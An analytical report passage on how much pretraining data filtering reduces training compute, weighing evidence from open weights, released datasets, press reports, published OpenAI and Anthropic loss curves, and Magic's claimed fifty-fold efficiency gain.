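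If a developer releases a model's weights, researchers can look for traces of the training text in them. *How Many Bytes Has a BPE Model Seen?* (2026) tries two ways of estimating how often certain rare tokens, which encode fragments of characters, appeared in models' training data. The first starts with token counts from public samples of web pages, code, mathematics and conversations, then applies assumptions about the training mix and its total size. The second uses the model's embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent its tokens.

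Training changes a token's embedding when the token appears in the text, so an unused embedding provides a baseline. Qwen's model has 243 rows in its embedding table that don't correspond to any token. Comparing them with the rows for rare tokens can indicate whether those tokens appeared in the training data. The baseline is imperfect because weight decay may have shrunk the unused rows, and some models have few or no such rows. This method could help test whether a model trained on a particular language or script. It can't recover the pages that a filter rejected, and it doesn't work on closed models.

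The next table summarises how much each kind of evidence can support.

| Evidence | What it can establish | What usually remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Released dataset | Which documents survived and how many copies they have | Whether the final run used them unchanged |
| Technical report with counts | The stated steps, supply and mix | Thresholds, and how much compute each step saved |
| Open weights | Whether the model probably encountered certain kinds of token | Which filter the developer used |
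| System card | That the company did some filtering | Strictness, token total and repetition |
| Legally required summary | Broad sources, crawlers and use of synthetic text | Tokens and epochs for each source |
| Court record | That a developer obtained a particular collection | How much of it the model trained on |
| Executive's remark | A result that the company says it achieved | What caused the result |

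### Press reports and launch claims

Executives' remarks often reach the public through several intermediaries. 凤凰网's *微软AI负责人：自研模型MAI-Base-2性能超OpenAI同类，算力仅其四分之一* (2026), a Chinese news story, relays a Business Insider report of a Microsoft staff meeting. According to the story, Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, told employees that the company's new base model, MAI-Base-2, was stronger than the one behind OpenAI's GPT-5.6 despite using a quarter of the training compute. He also said it needed a twelfth as much compute as an unnamed DeepSeek model.

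If the comparison with OpenAI is accurate, Microsoft's whole training method has a compute multiplier of at least 4 over OpenAI's on the tests Microsoft used. Suleyman said the company had made the comparison privately, partly from technical information about OpenAI's models. The story doesn't attribute the saving to data. MAI-Base-2 has 2.8 trillion parameters, 80 billion of them active, and its design could account for much of the difference. The remark is therefore evidence of a large efficiency gap between the two developers, but not of a gap between their filters.

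Moonshot's Kimi models show how little a developer's launch statements can reveal about its data. *Kimi K2* (2025) gives a pretraining total of 15.5 trillion tokens. When Moonshot launched Kimi K3 in 2026, *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works* listed the training datasets and methods as undisclosed. Moonshot promised more details in a technical report, *Kimi K3* (2026), whose abstract credits a 2.5-fold gain in scaling efficiency over Kimi K2 to several changes in the network's design and to "refined training and data recipes".

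A "data recipe" could mean a stricter filter, a looser one, new domain weights, more synthetic text or a different order of training, so we can't infer the filtering method from the term. If the gains multiply and the other changes didn't make training less efficient, the 2.5-fold total is a rough upper bound on how much the new data recipe reduced training compute relative to the old one. Filtering would account for only part of that reduction.

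Benchmark scores are no better as a sign of good filtering, because developers can raise them in other ways during pretraining. NVIDIA generated questions and answers modelled on the training sections of public benchmarks and added them to a 100-billion-token training run. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* reports that this raised accuracy on GPQA, a set of hard science questions, from 30.8 to 41.9. NVIDIA excluded the test questions, so the gain wasn't ordinary leakage. An outsider who saw only the higher score might have credited it to better filtering.

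## Estimating how much of the ceiling has been used

Existing filters already deliver part of the saving that selection can give, and better filters could add the rest. Compute savings multiply, so the natural measure of the part already delivered is a ratio of logarithms:

share used = ln(gain achieved) / ln(ceiling)

The gain and the ceiling must refer to the same baseline, yardstick and training budget. If filters cut compute by a factor of 5 and the ceiling is a factor of 10, the share of the ceiling used is ln 5 / ln 10, or 70 percent, and perfect selection would cut compute by another factor of 2.

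Counting units of compute gives a different answer. Suppose the baseline run takes 100 units, existing filters cut this to 20, and perfect selection would cut it to 10. Filters have then removed 80 of the 90 units that selection could remove, or 89 percent. The remaining gain looks trivial by this measure, but it would halve the compute for every future run, and the logarithmic scale counts every halving equally.

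The next table keeps the gain at 5 and changes the ceiling.

| Ceiling | Share used | Gain left |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 90% | 1.2 |
| 10 | 70% | 2 |
| 20 | 54% | 4 |
| 50 | 41% | 10 |

Nobody has measured the ceiling. The best selector so far gives only a lower bound on it, so using that bound as the ceiling probably overstates the share that has been used.

A worse baseline also raises the share. If simple rules save a factor of 3 over raw text, measuring from raw text turns a gain of 5 under a ceiling of 10 into a gain of 15 under a ceiling of 30. The share rises from 70 to 80 percent, but the developer could still gain the same factor of 2. The share can be negative if a filter does more harm than good at the chosen budget. In the worked calculation for a heavily overtrained run of 5 × 10²⁶ operations, the strict set had an advantage of 0.9, while the best mix had 1.2.

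### Whether newer open datasets gain less

If the easy gains come first, each generation of open datasets should improve on the last by a smaller factor. *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026) has the longest public series, comparing datasets from 2019 to 2025, but its steps were too uneven to show whether the gains are shrinking.

NVIDIA's runs with 8 billion parameters compare three datasets more cleanly. The ten-task average rose by 3.8 points from FineWeb-Edu to DCLM and by another 3.1 points from DCLM to the high-quality part of Nemotron-CC. Li and colleagues' runs imply that the first step cuts compute by a factor of 2.1 to 3.2. If each doubling of compute adds the same number of points, the second step cuts it by a factor of about 1.8 to 2.6. The second saving is only slightly smaller, but it includes the effect of synthetic rewriting, so filtering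 alone could save much less. FineWeb-Edu and DCLM also both date from 2024, so they are competing datasets more than successive generations.

Better evidence of shrinking gains comes from attempts to improve on DCLM's classifier, or on text that had already passed it. The table lists the extra savings estimated in earlier sections.

| Method | Extra saving | Yardstick |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking by similarity to other benchmarks | 1.2 to 1.6 | Ten benchmarks it did not target |
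| Classifier trained on a language model's judgements | 1.35 | Loss on web text |
| Influence of documents in groups | 1.2 to 1.3 | 22-task average |
| Reweighting domains | 1.2 to 1.3 | Nine-task average |

DCLM's classifier cuts the compute needed by a factor of 2.6 compared with rule-cleaned text. None of these methods comes close to adding another saving that large, though they use very different information. This is roughly what we'd expect if most of the easy gains had already been made.

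Some evidence goes against this. BETR, the ranking method, beat DCLM's classifier by a factor of 1.8 on rule-cleaned text and 2.5 on Nemotron-CC when it targeted the benchmarks used for testing. Generative curation, which uses a language model to extract and select text, lowered bits per byte by up to 12.9 percent. With d = 0.129, the formula M = (1 − d)^(−1/a) gives a multiplier of 2.5 if the scaling exponent a is 0.15, 4 if it is 0.10, and 16 if it is 0.05. The multiplier would be higher if some of the loss is irreducible.

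The largest unexplained gain is also the hardest to convert into an estimate of the ceiling. The language model replaced both the text extractor and the filter, so the result could mean that better selection could still gain a lot, or that earlier pipelines extracted text from pages badly.

### A range for open datasets

The four extra savings give a rough range for a developer who filters as strictly as DCLM does. The baseline is rule-cleaned text, the gain achieved is 2.6, and the compute budgets are the ones used in the experiments, up to about 10²² operations.

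| Assumption | Gain left | Ceiling | Share used |
|---|---|---|---|
| The four methods find the same improvement, and nothing else remains | 1.2 | 3.1 | 84% |
| BETR's targeted result on rule-cleaned text is the limit | 1.8 | 4.7 | 62% |
| The four gains multiply in full, each at the top of its range | 3.7 | 9.5 | 42% |

This gives a range of roughly 40 to 85 percent. The top of the range applies only to a measure of general ability. On BETR's ten target benchmarks, a selector has already reached 4.7, so the share of the ceiling used there can't be above 62 percent. The bottom holds only if the gains are independent, which is unlikely because mixing and filtering overlapped heavily when Wettig and colleagues combined them.

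Neither end of the range is a firm limit. If generative curation's 12.9 percent corresponded to a fourfold compute saving over DCLM's filter, and all of it came from selection, the ceiling would be at least 10.4 and the share already used at most 41 percent. A developer who already trains on text from that method would have used a larger share.

The range combines results from small models, measured in several different ways, and it doesn't apply to frontier compute budgets. At those budgets, repeating data lowers both the gain from a strict filter and the ceiling, though not necessarily by the same factor.

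### Pretraining loss at OpenAI and Anthropic

The best new evidence on frontier developers is a pair of loss curves, one published by OpenAI in November 2026 and the other by Anthropic in December. Each company tests its base models, before any reinforcement learning, on a fixed set of text. Pachocki writes that OpenAI hesitated to publish its measurements because they show competitors more clearly where it stands.

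The next table gives some of the losses. The OpenAI figures for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 are approximate and come from overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). The rest come from a Chinese news report, 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026).

| OpenAI model | Loss | Anthropic model | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | Claude 1 | 0.313 |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | Claude 3 Opus | 0.295 |
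| GPT-4o | 0.904 | Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | Claude Mythos Preview | 0.250 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 0.237 |
| Unreleased model, November 2026 | 0.732 | Unreleased model, November 2026 | 0.225 |

Anthropic's lower numbers don't mean that its models are better, because the companies use different test sets.

Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, of the AI evaluation group METR, fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's losses, leaving out the unreleased model. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. The ratio depends on the fit, and METR now puts it at about 4 to 10, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report.

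METR also thinks Anthropic's loss has fallen faster in 2026, though less clearly. A rough calculation from the figures above agrees. The loss fell by about 0.020 a year from Claude 1 in March 2023 to Mythos Preview in April 2026, and then at a rate of about 0.043 a year until the unreleased model of November 2026. That is about twice as fast, compared with METR's estimate of 4 to 10 times for OpenAI.

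The curves do show that pretraining has not stalled, as Raschka (2026) concludes from OpenAI's data in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*. Reinforcement learning can't explain the fall in loss, because the companies measure loss before that stage. Pachocki also expects further progress. According to overfeed.news, he anticipates new transformative capabilities once losses reach about 0.68 to 0.70.

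### Why the curves can't isolate filtering

OpenAI's chart shows loss against time, and Raschka would like to see the same plot with training compute on the horizontal axis. To see why this matters, suppose a developer's recipe has improved by a compute multiplier M since some starting date. The scaling law becomes

L = E + k(M × C)⁻ᵃ

Loss depends on the product M × C, which is called effective compute. A developer can get the same fall in loss by training for ten times as long or by using a recipe ten times as efficient. The next table shows how much effective compute would have to grow for OpenAI's loss to fall from GPT-4o's 0.904 to GPT-6.2 Astra's 0.761, under different assumptions about the curve.

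| Irreducible loss E | a = 0.05 | a = 0.10 | a = 0.15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31 times | 5.6 times | 3.2 times |
| 0.4 | 790 times | 28 times | 9.3 times |

The values of E and a are illustrative because OpenAI's report of its losses doesn't include enough information to determine them. The answers differ by a factor of about 250. A bigger run could account for the smaller figures without any improvement in the data.

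If OpenAI added compute to its chart, outsiders could estimate M, but M is the multiplier for the whole recipe, so it would combine the effects of architecture, optimiser, text extraction, filtering, mixture weights, newly collected text and synthetic text. We would need a run that changed only the filter to isolate the effect of filtering.

The speed of the recent fall in loss suggests that filtering isn't the main cause. With E = 0 and a = 0.10, a fall of 0.156 a year from the losses of early 2026 requires effective compute to grow about 6.5-fold a year. At that rate, filtering alone would have reached a tenfold ceiling in about 15 months. With a higher E, the required growth is faster, and filtering would reach the ceiling sooner.

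OpenAI measured loss on its own codebase, which further weakens the connection to web filtering. A better filter for English web pages might lower that loss a little, but the amount and quality of code in the training mix probably matter much more. A developer could greatly lower this loss by raising the share of code in its training mix from 20 to 50 percent, without changing any quality filter.

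Kaplan, who published Anthropic's curve, says developers can also raise the loss without weakening the finished model, by changing the learning-rate schedule at the end of training or adding other training objectives, 机器之心 reports. These are objections to using loss as a regulatory limit, but they apply equally to inferring a data recipe from loss.

Benchmark scores for finished models aren't a reliable measure of how much filtering has improved, because they also reflect reinforcement learning. GPT-4o and o1, an early reasoning model, have almost the same pretraining loss, but GPT-4o scores 127 and o1 scores 142.5 on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than either but scores 137, below o1. A developer's benchmark scores could therefore rise because of reinforcement learning even if its filters stayed the same.

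### Other explanations for OpenAI's faster progress

The user gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, that OpenAI struggled to scale up pretraining for about two years, then fixed the problems, applied the accumulated improvements all at once, and used computing capacity that had built up in the meantime. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described a model from around March 2026, code-named Spud, as the result of two years of research. The five or six months between Spud and GPT-6.2 would leave time for another large run, since outsiders estimate that such runs take three or four months.

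gw doesn't claim to know that this is true, but thinks other explanations should have to beat it. The data fit it quite well. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that there was little difference in pretraining loss between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, and that the improvement resumed with GPT-5.3. If we ignore the break and average over the four years from GPT-3.5 to GPT-6.2 Astra, the loss fell by about 0.057 a year. That is 2.6 times the earlier rate, not 7. Part of the sevenfold ratio comes from an unusually flat period before 2026.

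Under this explanation, better filters might still have contributed, since OpenAI could have developed several over two years and first used them in Spud. The sudden fall would then reflect when the company applied its improvements, and we could infer hardly anything from it about how quickly the company was finding them.

The break may also be partly a measurement artefact. Mowshowitz reports that Toby Ord, a philosopher who writes about AI, is concerned about this, and that OpenAI admits its held-out dataset is small. Mowshowitz himself doubts that an artefact explains the shape of the curve. The small size matters less because OpenAI tests every model on the same text. An unusually easy or hard file therefore affects all of them, and random error is unlikely to produce a steady decline over several models.

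OpenAI changed tokenizers between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz notes a concern that the published losses may not correct for this. If the newer tokenizer produces longer tokens on this code, an uncorrected loss per token would hide some of GPT-4o's improvement and make the trend in loss before 2026 look too flat. The tokenizer change came too early to explain the steep fall in loss since February 2026, unless OpenAI changed tokenizers again.

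Ord has also objected that recent models train with more emphasis on code, so a code test exaggerates their general progress. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov measured the losses of 19 open-weight reasoning models on web text, code and miscellaneous data, all from after the models' training cut-offs. The three sets of losses correlated strongly, which makes a purely code-specific improvement less likely but doesn't rule one out at OpenAI. The models came from different developers and ranged from 8 billion to a trillion parameters, and bigger models tend to predict everything better, so the losses could correlate strongly even if one developer had shifted its data towards code.

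Neither Epoch's capability index nor METR's shows the early-2026 break that appears in the loss curve. A METR research note, as described by Techkoll, offers a tentative explanation. Models also differ in how well they use additional output tokens, for example to reason at length, and getting better at this can raise benchmark scores even when pretraining loss barely changes. OpenAI's models may have improved mainly in this way before 2026 and mainly in pretraining since. If so, the break in the loss curve is real but still has no particular connection to filtering.

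### Magic's fifty-fold saving

*>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026), by Magic, a company that trains coding models, plots a result against compute. It reports that Magic matched DeepSeek V4 Pro's base model with about 50 times less training compute. The run took around half as much compute as GPT-3 and cost about $500,000. Magic then scaled up tenfold and got lower losses than every publicly available open base model.

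Magic measured loss in bits per byte on held-out text. The test code came from Magic's codebase and from private codebases it bought from startups. Magic also tested on recent research papers with few citations and on Kimi K3's solutions to private maths problems. To prevent leakage, it removed test documents that shared a 96-character passage with the training data. DeepSeek V4 Pro's losses fall within the range of Magic's training runs, so the comparison doesn't depend on extrapolation.

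| Held-out text | Saving over DeepSeek V4 Pro | Saving over Kimi K2 | Saving over Nemotron 3 Ultra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private code | 48 | 31 | 47 |
| Research papers | 45 | 41 | 35 |
| Maths reasoning | 127 | 58 | 15 |

Magic attributes these savings to the combined effect of tens of changes to the architecture, optimiser, training objective and data curation, without separating the contribution of data from that of algorithms. If the effects multiply and every change helped, data curation could account for a factor of anywhere from 1 to 48 on private code.

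| Data's share of the logarithmic gain | Saving from data | Saving from everything else |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 48 |
| A quarter | 2.6 | 18 |
| Half | 6.9 | 6.9 |
| Two-thirds, as in Patel and Han's comparison | 13 | 3.8 |
| All | 48 | 1 |

The estimate of a 13-fold saving from data relies on the two-thirds figure, which comes from tiny models and public datasets. There is no good reason to apply that figure to Magic. Data curation also covers more than filtering, so Magic may have gained from collecting better code, extracting text more accurately or changing its mixture weights.

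The results by subject suggest that the training mix mattered. Compared with DeepSeek V4 Pro, Magic's compute saving was 120-fold on computer science papers, 48-fold on engineering, 29-fold on physics and 21-fold on maths. A better optimiser should help all four subjects about equally, but a mix that favours computing would produce this kind of difference. Magic says it wants the best model for coding and AI research, and it gives lower priority to subjects such as local news, sport and facts about notable people. However, the conversion from loss to compute also differs between subjects, so the sixfold spread doesn't isolate the effect of the mix.

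Some of the saving may not come from better data or algorithms. DeepSeek heavily overtrained its models, which takes more training compute to reach a given loss. In the earlier example, where model size and tokens each account for half the reducible loss with an exponent of 0.3, training at 600 tokens per parameter instead of 20 takes about 2.3 times as much compute. If Magic trained close to the compute-optimal ratio, correcting for this alone would reduce the 48-fold saving on code to about 21-fold. Magic's horizontal axis also includes only the 6ND training operations, which leaves out any compute spent selecting or generating data.

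The result is strong evidence that DeepSeek's overall recipe was far from the most efficient possible for code and technical text, but much weaker evidence about its filter. If better filtering contributed even a factor of 2 to the 48-fold saving, and the better text was already in DeepSeek's crawl, then it could have reduced the compute DeepSeek needed to reach the same scores on these tests by at least a factor of 2. But the saving could have arisen even if the two companies' filters were equally good.
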